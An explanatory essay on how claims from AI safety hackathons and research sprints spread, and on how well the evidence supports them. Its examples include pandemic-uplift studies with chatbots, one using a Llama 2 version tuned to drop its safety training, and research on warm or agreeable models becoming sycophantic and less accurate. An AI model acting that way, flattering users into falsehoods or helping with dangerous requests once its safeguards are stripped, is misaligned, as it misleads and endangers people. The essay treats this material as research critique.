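# How claims from short research sprints spread through AI safety discourse

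## What research sprints are and what they produce

A research sprint is an event, lasting from about an hour to a few days, in which teams produce a research result. The most common kind is the hackathon. Sprints have become a regular part of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and many participants are new to the field. At the end, each team submits a sprint report, a short write-up of what it tried and what it found. Forum posts, news stories, academic papers and advice to governments cite some of these findings, and their readers may never learn that the experiment took a weekend.

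Hackathons began outside research. Falk, Nolte and colleagues (2022), in *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice*, trace them to the early 2000s, when small groups of mostly junior developers wrote software together for pizza and perhaps the prospect of a job. They define a hackathon as a time-bounded, participant-driven event with a goal chosen by the organisers, where people from different backgrounds work in teams and try to make something they can share. Hackathons allow some practices that a laboratory would discourage. Organisers urge participants to work outside their expertise, and it is acceptable for a team to finish with nothing. Falk and colleagues add that people often pick tasks they know nothing about, because they came to learn, and that teams plan little beforehand.

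### From one hour to one week

The shortest sprint to have a lasting influence took place in a 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The course split non-scientist students and instructors into three groups of three or four, gave each group one computer with access to several chatbots, and asked them to find out whether the chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. After sixty minutes the groups reported what they had found. Their reports became the basis of *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), which was drafted by the senior researcher who had conceived the study. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that it was "a qualitative classroom exercise" without repeated prompts or detailed records, and that the only replication was having three groups instead of one.

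A weekend hackathon gives a team about 48 hours, and fewer in practice. At the Berkeley site of a hackathon on AI governance in early 2026, Apart Research, a large organiser of such events, scheduled five hours on Friday evening and ten on each of the following days. Teams have to form, agree on a question, get code running, collect results and write them up in that time. The required output is small. *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, the announcement of a May 2024 event, asked teams of one to five people for a PDF that a jury would judge. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes each submission to an April 2026 biosecurity event as a "research MVP", meaning a short write-up plus any code and data. MVP stands for minimum viable product, the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product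 that is worth giving to users.

Week-long sprints can produce more, especially when they follow teaching. ARENA, a London training programme in the technical skills of AI safety, ended its early 2026 course with five days of capstone projects, after three weeks of compulsory teaching and one optional week. Its 29 participants were selected from about 370 applicants. Seven held or were pursuing technical doctorates, and seven had worked for at least a year as software engineers. Even so, some wanted the capstone to be longer.

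Another course project shows how much data a small study can now contain. For an Oxford AI Safety Initiative course, Julius Kamp tested whether Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, could strengthen or suppress a concept in its internal activity when told to think, or not to think, about it. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kamp used 50 concepts and 50 neutral sentences, collected 5,050 outputs, and had another AI model score part of the results. Outputs in these numbers are easy to collect, but they don't establish whether the score measures what its author thinks it measures, and a short project runs out of time sooner on questions like that.

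Organisers use the word "sprint" loosely. BlueDot Impact uses it in *Technical AI Safety Project* for a guided project course with regular group discussions, which has little in common with a weekend event except the aim of finishing something.

Fellowships last much longer than hackathons. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a full-time research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, in which fellows develop a project with one or more mentors. According to MATS, each fellow also has a research manager, and more than 80% go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. LASR Labs ran a 13-week programme in London in the summer and autumn of 2026. Its fellows spent an opening "week 0", longer than an entire hackathon, learning about and criticising candidate projects.

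Professional researchers can also work fast, and they sometimes call the result a hackathon. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), 17 recruits in the Boston area spent one to three hours questioning two versions of a chatbot about obtaining a dangerous virus. The recruits were closer to test subjects than to authors, and the time limit applied only to them. The research team chose the task and the models, scored the chat logs against its own checklist, did its own testing of the model wherever participants had missed something, and wrote the paper. At a weekend hackathon, the same few people design, run and interpret the study before a single deadline, without a separate team that has more time.

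### Apart Research

Apart Research, a remote-first organisation, treats its 48-hour hackathons as the first stage of a longer programme. Promising participants move on to the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning a hackathon idea into a research proposal. In the Fellowship that follows, participants spend four to six months turning the proposal into a conference paper. Apart Research describes this as "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit", and regards dropping people after a hackathon or the Studio as a strength of the design because it leaves more support for those who remain.

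By November 2025, Apart Research, with about four full-time staff, had counted 45 hackathons, more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports, or about one report for every ten participants. If teams generally have at most five members, as the 2024 rules specified, at least half of the participants never submitted anything. Only 45 hackathon participants had entered the Studio since it started in December 2024. The Fellowship, which began in 2023, had taken 105 fellows and led to 22 peer-reviewed publications.

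Early in 2026, Apart Research updated its figures to more than 6,000 participants and 55 events in over 200 locations. Ten more events in about ten weeks is a steep rise for an organisation of that size, and the later total may include kinds of event that the earlier one left out. The number of reports has certainly grown. An event on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew 70 projects, by the count of Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, and one in June drew 216. Those 286 projects equal more than half of the 485 reports Apart had gathered by November 2025.

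### Who takes part

The June event, the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, had 17 physical sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Gelves (2026), who organised the Bogotá site, gives an unusually detailed account of it in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. For roughly 40 places in a rented house, 179 people applied. On the first day 33 came, and 25 of them, working in 11 teams, submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published work in the field, and nine had at most taken a course or read about it. Gelves, a political scientist, had never attended a hackathon before running this one.

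Working conditions also affect the results. Apart says that each team at its hackathons normally receives $400 in free computing credits, but the Bogotá site secured none, and its internet connection was unreliable. Participants used their own mobile data and paid for their own processor time. The strongest technical mentors were available only online. Twelve people stayed until five in the morning to finish. A team working under these conditions has good reason to choose a small model and a small sample, and little chance of catching faulty measurements before the weekend ends.

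Yet the Bogotá teams did well against the other sites, with 4 of the 13 prizes and honourable mentions across the whole event, although organisers had reserved the winning places by region. One winning project was an open dataset of attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones. Another examined which steps in a model's reasoning fix a social bias in its answer. An honourable mention went to a study of why models become less likely to refuse requests when they act as agents, carrying out tasks instead of only answering questions. Newcomers to AI safety may know a great deal about other subjects. Knowledge of Colombia's armed groups probably helps more with the drone dataset than machine learning experience would, but outside knowledge does not have the same advantage for claims about a model's internal workings.

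Organisers elsewhere struggled to get participants to do research at all. AI Safety México ran two sites for the same event, with 65 attendees and 19 projects. None of the attendees had done AI safety research before. Many expected to build a product, and mentors had to steer them towards a research question after a rehearsal on the first day. At Georgia Tech, a student group added a safety track to a general AI hackathon and received entries from 16 teams. Yixiong, a co-director of the group, judged six entries solid or relevant and called the rest "very noisy", partly because teams could enter the same project in as many tracks as they liked.

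### What organisers want from a sprint

Findings are only one of the organisers' aims, and often not the main one. Apart Research says it uses "high-volume weekend hackathons to filter for talent", and by that standard a weekend that turns up two future researchers but no sound result is a success. In a reply to critics, it argued that the events let people show their ability regardless of their CV, and said that most of its staff time goes to its longer programmes. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, granted $130,050 towards four of the hackathons and described their content as "small projects related to AI alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

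Participants have similar incentives. The Berkeley event offered a $2,000 prize pool and a fast track to two fellowships and to job interviews at a company that co-hosted it. A sprint report is therefore partly a work sample, and its authors gain more from having a result to show than from spending the last afternoon looking for flaws in it. They also have some reason to be careful, since judges at Apart's events score rigour along with novelty and impact, and a careless report reflects badly on its authors. Still, a sprint report is better evidence of what a team can do in two days than of how AI models behave.

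Organisers also look to the whole batch of reports for ideas. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues argue that a hackathon produces many independent attempts at the same problems, from a wider pool of people than a specialist conference attracts, and so can indicate which problems are tractable and which the field has overlooked. This argument is reasonable, and it does not depend on any single report being right. But someone who cites a sprint finding takes one report from the batch, usually one of the more interesting ones. If all 216 teams at the June event had tested for effects that did not exist, using the conventional 5% significance threshold, about 11 would have found an effect anyway. This arithmetic does not apply to the many real projects that were datasets, tools or policy proposals, but it gives readers of the experiments a reason to ask how many other teams tried something similar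 and found nothing.

Apart Research also lets other organisations commission hackathons. One of these produced hundreds of test tasks for METR, a group that measures the abilities of AI models, and helped METR find people to hire. Such tasks are not themselves claims about the world, but a study that uses them can produce claims.

### Where the findings go

Hackathon results reach the public most quickly through forum posts. Much of the informal debate in AI safety takes place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where authors can publish without peer review and readers vote and comment afterwards. *Apart Research*, an index on LessWrong by Kran, habryka and Hoelscher-Obermaier, lists dozens of posts by or about the organisation. "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", which Joseph Miller and Clement Neo developed from a hackathon project, has 143 points from readers' votes, while summaries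 of two hackathons have 81 and 22. Newsletters then cover individual posts. For example, after Kamp's study of Gemma appeared on LessWrong, MINT Research summarised it in July 2026 for readers who follow work on AI evaluation.

Sprint results can also be shared more formally. The best projects from the January 2026 hackathon became posters at a workshop in Paris the following month. Other work appears as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, as both of the MIT exercises on pandemic viruses did. A preprint looks much like a journal article, with an abstract and numbered references, and its layout can separate a result from its limits. Soice and colleagues mention in their abstract that the exercise took one hour, but they acknowledge that it was not a rigorous set of experiments in the methods section, which comes after the discussion and the policy recommendations.

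Sprint results also reach policy papers, in which think tanks, research institutes and public bodies recommend what governments or companies should do. Of the places these results appear, policy papers are the furthest removed from the original event. Apart Research counts among its achievements a contribution to a report on multi-agent risks, the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, which used results from a hackathon it organised with the Cooperative AI Foundation.

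## What a headline claim asserts and what would confirm it

A news story or policy paper that cites a sprint report seldom has room for more than one sentence from it, the headline claim. That claim may describe something a model did once, or it may predict what all future models will do. Evidence that settles the first kind of claim is of little use for the second. Most claims from sprints fall into one of five kinds.

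| Kind of claim | What it asserts | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do X | One documented case that others can check |
| Rate | A model does X a certain share of the time | A defined sample of prompts or tasks, scored consistently |
| Uplift | A model helps people do X more than other tools do | A control group that has only the other tools |
| Method | A technique works | Tests on new cases, against simpler alternatives |
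| Forecast | Future models will do X | An argument about trends, with data from more than one point in time |

*results from the language model hackathon*, the organisers' summary of a 2022 event, has examples of several of these. Over 44 hours, 15 participants experimented on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and submitted seven projects. One team tried to get the most harmful advice it could from the model, collected 123 responses and rated 115 of them dangerous. One dangerous response would have been enough to show that GPT-3 can give dangerous advice.

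It is much harder to show that a model cannot do something. Another participant gave GPT-3 a test of 30 nonsense syllogisms (e.g. all trees are fish, all fish are horses, so all trees are horses) and tried many wordings, but it never did well. Someone else might still find a wording that works, so the support for a claim of inability depends on how hard people have tried to find one.

The harmful-advice team also reported that OpenAI's warning system flagged only 22 of the 123 responses, or about 18%. As the summary acknowledges, the team made up its requests without any systematic procedure, so different requests could have produced a very different percentage from the same filter. The 101 unflagged responses are good evidence that the filter missed dangerous material, but they don't reliably show how often it did so for other users.

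A third project made a claim about a method. Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's accuracy from 35% to 81% on a task where the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. A reader of the summary called this a cool demonstration but asked for two more experiments, one to test whether the phrase would still help if it also appeared in all the worked examples in the prompt, and one to test whether a random string of text would work just as well. The examples had set up a misleading pattern, and anything that interrupted the pattern might have stopped the model from copying it. In that case the gain in accuracy would be real but not caused by step-by-step reasoning.

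None of the projects in the summary compared people using GPT-3 with people using something else, so none could support a claim about uplift. Uplift was the central issue in the two MIT exercises on pandemic viruses.

### The two pandemic exercises

In the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, three small groups of students without graduate-level training in the sciences questioned chatbots for an hour. They had already heard experts discuss biological risks, so they knew what a deliberate pandemic would involve. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, was available for only 25 questions, but students could also use search engines on their own devices.

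The exercise supports a capability claim. Chatbots answered most of what the groups asked, with only occasional refusals, and an expert would recognise some of the answers as correct. The abstract goes much further, forecasting that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". Later in the paper, Soice and colleagues write that chatbots cannot yet reliably take a non-expert through the whole process, and certainly not in an hour.

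A question about uplift falls between the capability claim and the forecast: whether the students learned more than they would have from an hour of searching the web. No group used only search engines. The students could also search during the exercise, so some of what they reported may not have come from chatbots.

Gopal and colleagues did include a comparison, but it addressed a different question. Their 17 participants, who ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Meta had publicly released the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has these can run and alter the model. One version kept its safety training, and outside developers had tuned the other to ignore it. The researchers instructed participants to pretend to have a malicious purpose and make it obvious, and 11 of the 17 followed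 these instructions closely.

The original version nearly always refused, and the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained everything needed, although one came very close. The research team then asked the altered model the missing questions and found that it could answer each of them. But the team already knew the answers, so its test shows that the model could produce the information for someone who knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong reply, but not what a novice would get out of it.

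Removing the safeguards made the model far more forthcoming, and all but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful. Comparing the two versions cannot show whether either was more useful than a search engine, because everyone could search the web throughout and nobody had to rely on web search alone.

The headline claim was again a forecast that releasing the weights of more capable future models will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards. Gopal and colleagues reasoned in two steps. First, future safeguards may be close to perfect, and a researcher can imitate them now by making only openly malicious requests, since even today's imperfect safeguards catch those. Second, future capability can be estimated by extrapolating from current performance to more complete and accurate answers. The first step is ingenious, and the hackathon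 tested it. The second relied on results from one base model at one point in time, which is too little to establish a trend.

### Substitution and blockers

In late 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced the biological citations in a policy paper on open models and found that several led back to the MIT classroom exercise. The resulting forum post, *Propaganda or Science*, proposes two principles for judging whether language models increase the danger of biological weapons.

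The principle of substitution requires evidence that a model provides, or will provide, information that people cannot easily get elsewhere. 1a3orn writes that there is no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder when an encyclopedia explains it too. The blocker principle requires evidence that missing information is a significant part of what stops people from building a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, which governments can control without censoring physics textbooks. If knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a perfect tutor could remove only that 0.1%.

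A control group can test for substitution because it lets researchers compare two sources of information. The blocker principle is harder to satisfy. Even a well-designed experiment cannot show how much this information matters to the finished weapon if it measures only what people learn from a chatbot. Showing that requires evidence about laboratory work, or about why past attempts failed.

1a3orn mainly criticizes Soice and colleagues for never discussing how much of the same information an ignorant person could find online. 1a3orn reports finding most of it with "a handful of Google searches". That is also weak evidence, because 1a3orn had read the paper and knew what to search for, much as the Gopal team knew what to ask its model.

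1a3orn objects to the second study for a different reason, arguing that if its conclusion concerns future models, an experiment on a current model is barely relevant to it. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that users could find the information elsewhere, and replied that language models make it quicker and easier to understand. 1a3orn reproduced their paragraph, replacing language models with "Google search". The altered paragraph reads just as well, but few people would accept it as a case for banning search engines.

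The team had given the altered model extra training on published virology papers, and critics of the first version also objected that the danger might come from those papers. A second version, posted on 1 November 2023, states that the extra training made no appreciable difference, but as 1a3orn points out, it reports no experiment comparing the model with and without that training.

1a3orn also complains that none of this research could have led to the conclusion that open models are safe. This is somewhat unfair to the Gopal study. Its participants might have learned nothing useful from the altered model, which would have made the paper difficult to write. But the experiment could not have shown that a search engine does the job equally well, the result sceptics most expected.

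One member of the Gopal team, speaking personally, agreed in the comments that a group restricted to web search would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed having one but decided against it. The team member conceded that without such a group, the study does not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. They also accepted that the paper could perhaps have made its case without the hackathon, but thought the event helped illustrate the point for policymakers, who would have found it less clear if experts had merely reported their own tests.

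The team member stood by the forecast, arguing that language models are useful because they act as cheap expert tutors, and that a tutor is worth having even when every fact is in the library. The team member also asked whether the sceptics would bet that language models will have almost no effect on biology research over the next three to ten years. Few people would take that bet today, but it concerns biology in general, and a tool can be valuable to trained biologists without getting a novice past the hardest steps. Another commenter, who favours open models, noted that paper and electric lighting also help weapon-makers, and wanted evidence that AI helps weapon-makers more than everyone else. A better comparison, proposed in a further reply, is between what AI does for attackers and what it does for defenders.

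On blockers, the team member argued that a tutor helps most with practical laboratory work, because beginners constantly need to ask someone more experienced what to try next. 1a3orn responded that such questions are innocent in themselves and that closed models also answer them, so keeping weights private would not prevent that help.

By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that nobody had shown uplift from 2023 models. They still disagreed about future models, and a better-designed hackathon alone could not have settled that question. Researchers have since run controlled trials of uplift on newer models.

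### Friendly questions and friendly assistants

*Internal Conflict in GPT-3*, by Zaki, Ring and Baskakovs, won first prize at the 2022 hackathon. The team submitted it 59 seconds before the deadline. They gave GPT-3 plainly false statements, such as that eggs are vegan, and checked whether it corrected them. They varied the assistant's instructions and the user's manner. The instructions told the assistant to be truthful and correct false statements, and some versions added that it was "very agreeable" or "very friendly". The user's manner ranged from a plain "did you know" to gushing enthusiasm.

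According to the organisers' summary, GPT-3 was more truthful when told only to be truthful than when told to be agreeable as well. The headline version is that GPT-3 is less truthful when also prompted to be friendly. One judge praised the project for showing the downside of prompting for helpfulness. Agreeableness, friendliness and helpfulness are different traits, and an instruction to be agreeable is close to an instruction to agree. The organisers' summary then generalises from GPT-3 to AI assistants, stating that friendliness and agreeableness will make a truthful assistant less truthful and that this has implications for customer-service chatbots.

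The experiment also needed a control that replaced the instruction to be friendly with a different one, such as to be very brief. Any second instruction might have made GPT-3 less likely to follow the instruction to correct errors. Without this control, the team could not tell whether friendliness mattered or whether two instructions are harder to follow than one.

Studies of how politely users phrase their questions would neither confirm nor refute a claim about friendly assistants, and their results conflict. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones and found 80.8% accuracy for very polite versions and 84.8% for very rude ones, a difference of two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found instead that models did better with neutral or very polite wording than with very rude wording in 27 of 36 comparisons, although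 Gemini, Google's model, was fairly stable. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, cites an older test of ChatGPT 4 at eight levels of politeness. The lowest score, about 74%, and the highest, about 79%, came at neighbouring levels, which looks more like noise than an effect of politeness.

Research on warm assistants bears on the claim more directly. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o make the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. On questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers about 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract reports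 an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the 7.4-point average on plain questions.

They also included the kind of control the hackathon project lacked, training some of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate. In another test, they instructed the original models to be warm without further training, which is much closer to what Zaki and colleagues did. Accuracy again fell, but by less, and not consistently across models and tasks.

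*Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which replaced "makes" with "can". The journal version extends the cold training and the warm instructions from two models to three, and states that other ways of making a model warm may not have the same effect.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested agreeableness itself. They had 13 small open models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and measured how often each character endorsed a user's opinions. More agreeable characters agreed with users more in nine models, but less in the largest, GPT-OSS 20B. Most of the models also agreed with users less when playing a character than when answering as a plain assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored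 0.36 for agreement as a plain assistant and averaged 0.05 across the characters. The hackathon claim was about adding a trait to an ordinary assistant, and this comparison is rather unfavourable to it. The opinions tested also concerned ethics, politics and personal choices, where agreeing need not mean saying something false.

The most direct challenge to the warmth research came in October 2026, when Shi, Mehreen and colleagues published *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on about 15,900 conversations from the same public collection that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. One training set had warm replies and another kept the original replies. Training on the original replies often harmed performance as much as training on the warm ones. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a school mathematics test fell 14 points after training on the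 original replies and rose 2 points after training on the warm ones. On a test of resistance to common falsehoods, the original replies lowered each model's accuracy at least as much as the warm ones did. On trivia questions, however, warm training lowered accuracy more for two of the three models.

Shi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the root cause is the mismatch between training conversations and test questions, not warmth. Their discussion of the results attributes the losses to both the mismatch and the tone, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better. If the conversations did all the harm, the cold models of Ibrahim and colleagues should have suffered too, and they did not. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and their Llama and Qwen models were much smaller than the ones that received cold training. Small models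 may lose more from any additional training.

They also tried giving models warm instructions without further training. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, while its medical reasoning score halved. The hackathon team had found an effect more than two years before the first of these warmth studies appeared. It exists in some models and on some tasks, but the general rule that the organisers drew from it does not hold.

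### What can happen to a claim afterwards

Later work narrowed the friendliness claim by supporting part of it, within limits that the original wording left out. Confirmation is one of four other possible outcomes, and it occurs when a later independent test supports a claim as worded. Capability claims are the easiest to confirm, because anyone can repeat the prompt while the model is still available.

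Refuting a claim requires a test that would have detected the effect if it existed, so a small study that finds no effect is rarely enough. It also depends on how broadly the claim is worded. The GPT-OSS 20B result would refute a claim that agreeable characters make every model more likely to agree, but not a claim about GPT-3 alone.

Newer models can make a claim outdated without anyone showing that it was wrong. Many current models reason in steps without being told to, so the gain from adding "Let's think step by step" to a GPT-3 prompt is now mostly of historical interest. Reassuring results also go out of date. None of the 17 participants in the Gopal study, which used Llama 2 in 2023, obtained everything they needed, but that result offers little comfort about models released three years later.

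Finally, the claim may go untested. Readers can easily mistake an untested claim for a confirmed one, because they will find no contradicting evidence in either case. Sometimes the chance to test it disappears. The harmful-advice team thought that OpenAI's filter was biased, because it flagged some requests and let through others that differed by only a few words. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-3 and the filter, so researchers can no longer check this by running a systematic set of requests.

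## How sprint reports are judged and reviewed

A sprint report can pass hackathon judges, forum readers, workshop organisers and conference reviewers without anyone rerunning its experiment. Each group looks for different things, and few reports get further than the judges.

### The judges

The April 2026 biosecurity hackathon had more than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations, who scored submissions on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity of presentation, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. CyberBio26's *Program*, the timetable of a workshop on security in biology, lists more than 85 submissions and more than 220 expert reviews for the hackathon, or about two or three reviews per project and five or six per judge. Judges have little time. *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, for example, scheduled the award ceremony for the Wednesday after the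 event, which left a few days at most for judging.

The April organisers also reviewed submissions for information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm, before publishing anything. They could withhold code and data that would make misuse easier, and they ruled out proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures. This review checks whether a finding is safe to publish, so a false finding can pass. It can also make a true finding harder to confirm, because outsiders cannot rerun an experiment if the organisers withhold its code.

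Judges cannot settle some biological claims by reading alone. In *Ideas for AI x bio hackathon projects*, a developer of DNA screening software recalls receiving reports of ways to evade such software that were not particularly useful, because it was unclear whether the disguised sequences would still function. A judge with only a short write-up and some code would have the same difficulty.

Other panels have been much smaller. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* covers an event on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The event drew 25 entries, and two judges made the final choice: Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Esben Kran of Apart Research. Participants had already rated one another's projects on five criteria, giving 1,085 ratings, or about 43 per project. If each criterion counted as a separate rating, only about nine people rated each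 project.

Rankings can rest on very few ratings. *GPT-6 Needs ARC Evals*, jakub151's proposal to legally require tests for dangerous capabilities, had only one rating when its page listed it first for relevance to its event's topic.

### What judges catch and miss

Judges' written comments are more informative than their scores. One winner of the interpretability hackathon, Alex Foote, built a program to find out what makes a single neuron in a language model respond. It took a text that strongly activated the neuron, cut it down to the essential words, and then swapped in other words to see which of them changed the response. Nanda called the project "really awesome" but pointed out a mistake. The model reads from left to right, so changing later words cannot affect a neuron's response at a given word. Nanda described that part of the method as "totally meaningless". Nanda could see this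 from knowing how the model works, without running any code, but a judge from another field could have missed it even after several readings.

Another winning team trained a neural network to play Connect Four and reported that it had "successfully detected" concepts in the network that humans could understand. Nanda commented, "It doesn't seem like you made much progress", but the project earned "strong points for an original and promising idea". Someone who saw only the team's slide and the prize would probably conclude that the method had worked.

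*TraCR-Supported Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Kran, ElliotJDavies and h6 entered in a different event, compares two small models, one compiled from a hand-written program and one trained on its task. The entry ranked first for novelty, based on four ratings. The team had reported that only the attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text) in the model's fourth layer seemed relevant, and that attention in the first three layers appeared redundant. An anonymous judge replied, "I don't think this statement is supported?" As far as the judge could tell, the team had looked at the earlier layers and seen nothing obviously useful, but had not deleted them to test whether the model still worked. The judge also asked whether the team had varied the length of the lists the model had to reverse, because reversing a list of fixed length is very easy.

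The clearest sign that judges do not rerun experiments comes from *Reverse Word Wizards*, an entry Cudon submitted for a three-person team, which tested how well language models could spell words backwards. One judge wondered why the sample was so small when the team could easily have generated more words. Another could not tell which prompts had produced the main figure, and thought the plot showed models doing better on nonsense words than on real ones, which seemed to contradict the text. The same judge wrote "seems reproducible", and reproducibility was the entry's highest score. The code was online, and running it might have answered both of that judge's questions.

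The entry came second overall. *Automated sandwiching and quantifying human LLM cooperation*, the organisers' post about the event, opens with a list of findings that includes the claim that a simple framework lets researchers study such phenomena "in-depth". The first judge had also praised the work's depth, given that the team had only 48 hours. The list leaves out the small sample and the confusing plot.

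### Why a prize does not mean a claim is correct

Rigour is the only one of the four criteria at the April event that bears directly on whether a claim is true. Suppose the organisers gave all four equal weight and scored them out of five. A report with 5 for novelty, 5 for impact, 2 for rigour and 4 for clarity would average 4. A more careful report with 4, 3, 4 and 4 on the same criteria would average 3.75 and rank below it.

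Judging on novelty and impact can also favour claims that turn out to be wrong. A finding may be new because nobody has looked for it before, or because others looked and found nothing. Impact usually means how much a finding would matter if it were true. For one of its hackathons, Apart Research asked judges whether the world would be safer if a project were fully carried out. A promising idea can do well on that question even if its first experiment was faulty. Ranking the entries also produces a winner even if all of them are flawed.

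### How far experts agree

Adding judges helps less if they disagree about what good research is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers prefer the same research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, spending about six minutes on it, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the raters had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

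Before discussion, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, researchers outside that pair agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for the 65 of 353 comparisons in which the researcher felt strongly confident, but 49% across all 353, so discussion alone did not increase agreement.

Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and included comparisons between proposals on different questions. They estimate 77% agreement on the resulting 92 pairs. This figure is the most likely to be quoted, but it covers only pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better.

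Recordings of the discussions help explain why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% a researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. In 23% researchers had different expectations about factual questions, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they valued importance, tractability and novelty differently.

A proposal has no results, so its reader has to predict whether the experiment will be worth running. Results can settle some disagreements between readers, such as whether a technique generalised to the cases the team tested, but the judge of a finished report also has to decide whether the measurements support the conclusion. The 53% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often hackathon judges agree. Misreading and ignorance of earlier work could affect either kind of judging.

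*InsightPro* (2026) makes a similar comparison for research ideas in 12 fields. Three experts scored 72 AI-generated ideas without knowing which system had produced each one. The average correlation between experts' scores was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. They agreed least about soundness. If the same is true of finished reports, rigour may be both the least reliable score that hackathon judges give and the one that matters most for correctness.

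Judges may also use different standards. *Review of alignment plan critiques* shows the judges' scores from a December 2023 contest in which participants criticised published safety research. One entry discussed a method that uses a weaker AI model to train a stronger one. Ramana Kumar gave it 9 out of 10 for accuracy, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gave it 7, and an anonymous judge gave it 4. Nate Soares gave it an overall rating of 2, mainly because it said little about whether the method would help prevent AI from killing everyone. Kumar and Soares could both have been right by their own standards, and the team would learn very little from an average of their scores.

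### Forum readers

Forum readers choose what to examine and how long to spend on it. Some go much further than a judge would. 1a3orn, for example, criticised the pandemic exercises after following a policy paper's citations back to the original studies. Others find an error by comparing two dates. A chart in *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a July 2026 post that did not come from a sprint, indicated that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper. A commenter pointed out that the model was released in October 2025, before the paper came out in December.

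Readers sometimes test a project themselves, especially if it is a tool with a public demonstration. One prize-winning hackathon tool looked for errors in scientific papers serious enough to justify retraction. A LessWrong reader tried it on a recent paper, and it gave a retraction score of 90%, largely because it treated the paper's date, December 2024, as being in the future. The reader ran it again and got 85%. This test took no special equipment, whereas repeating an experiment may require the original model, the exact prompts and money for computing.

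Nobody has to read a report at all. The word-reversal entry's page has judges' comments but none from other readers.

### From hackathon to workshop

Apart Research ran its January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation in coordination with the organisers of a workshop in Paris. More than 500 people in 26 countries took part, producing 70 projects. The best projects became posters at the workshop, where a panel discussion included an overview of the hackathon.

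Apart Research promised top teams "Guaranteed* acceptance" to present at a workshop in Paris on the application page for its *AI Manipulation Hackathon*. The asterisk suggests there were conditions, but Apart made the promise before any of the projects existed, so selection for the workshop depended largely on the hackathon's own judging rather than on a separate review. Someone who later sees "presented at a workshop" beside one of these projects could easily mistake it for a second, independent endorsement.

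Apart and its partners used the same route in April. Before the biosecurity hackathon, they proposed that CyberBio26 include a talk on its findings and three posters from the top teams. The three winners each had two minutes to introduce their work in a session shared with five other poster authors, followed by an hour for coffee and posters. The winning projects dealt with AI-designed proteins that might evade screening, a way to screen large orders of short DNA strands, and a test of whether screening can detect orders that a customer has split up. Specialists can question a team in person at a poster session, and someone who builds screening tools might spot a problem that the judges missed, but such conversations rarely leave a record for later readers.

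### Conference peer review

A few sprint projects become conference papers, usually after months of further work. Reviewers judge the expanded paper, so acceptance is not an endorsement of anything in the weekend report that the team has since dropped or changed.

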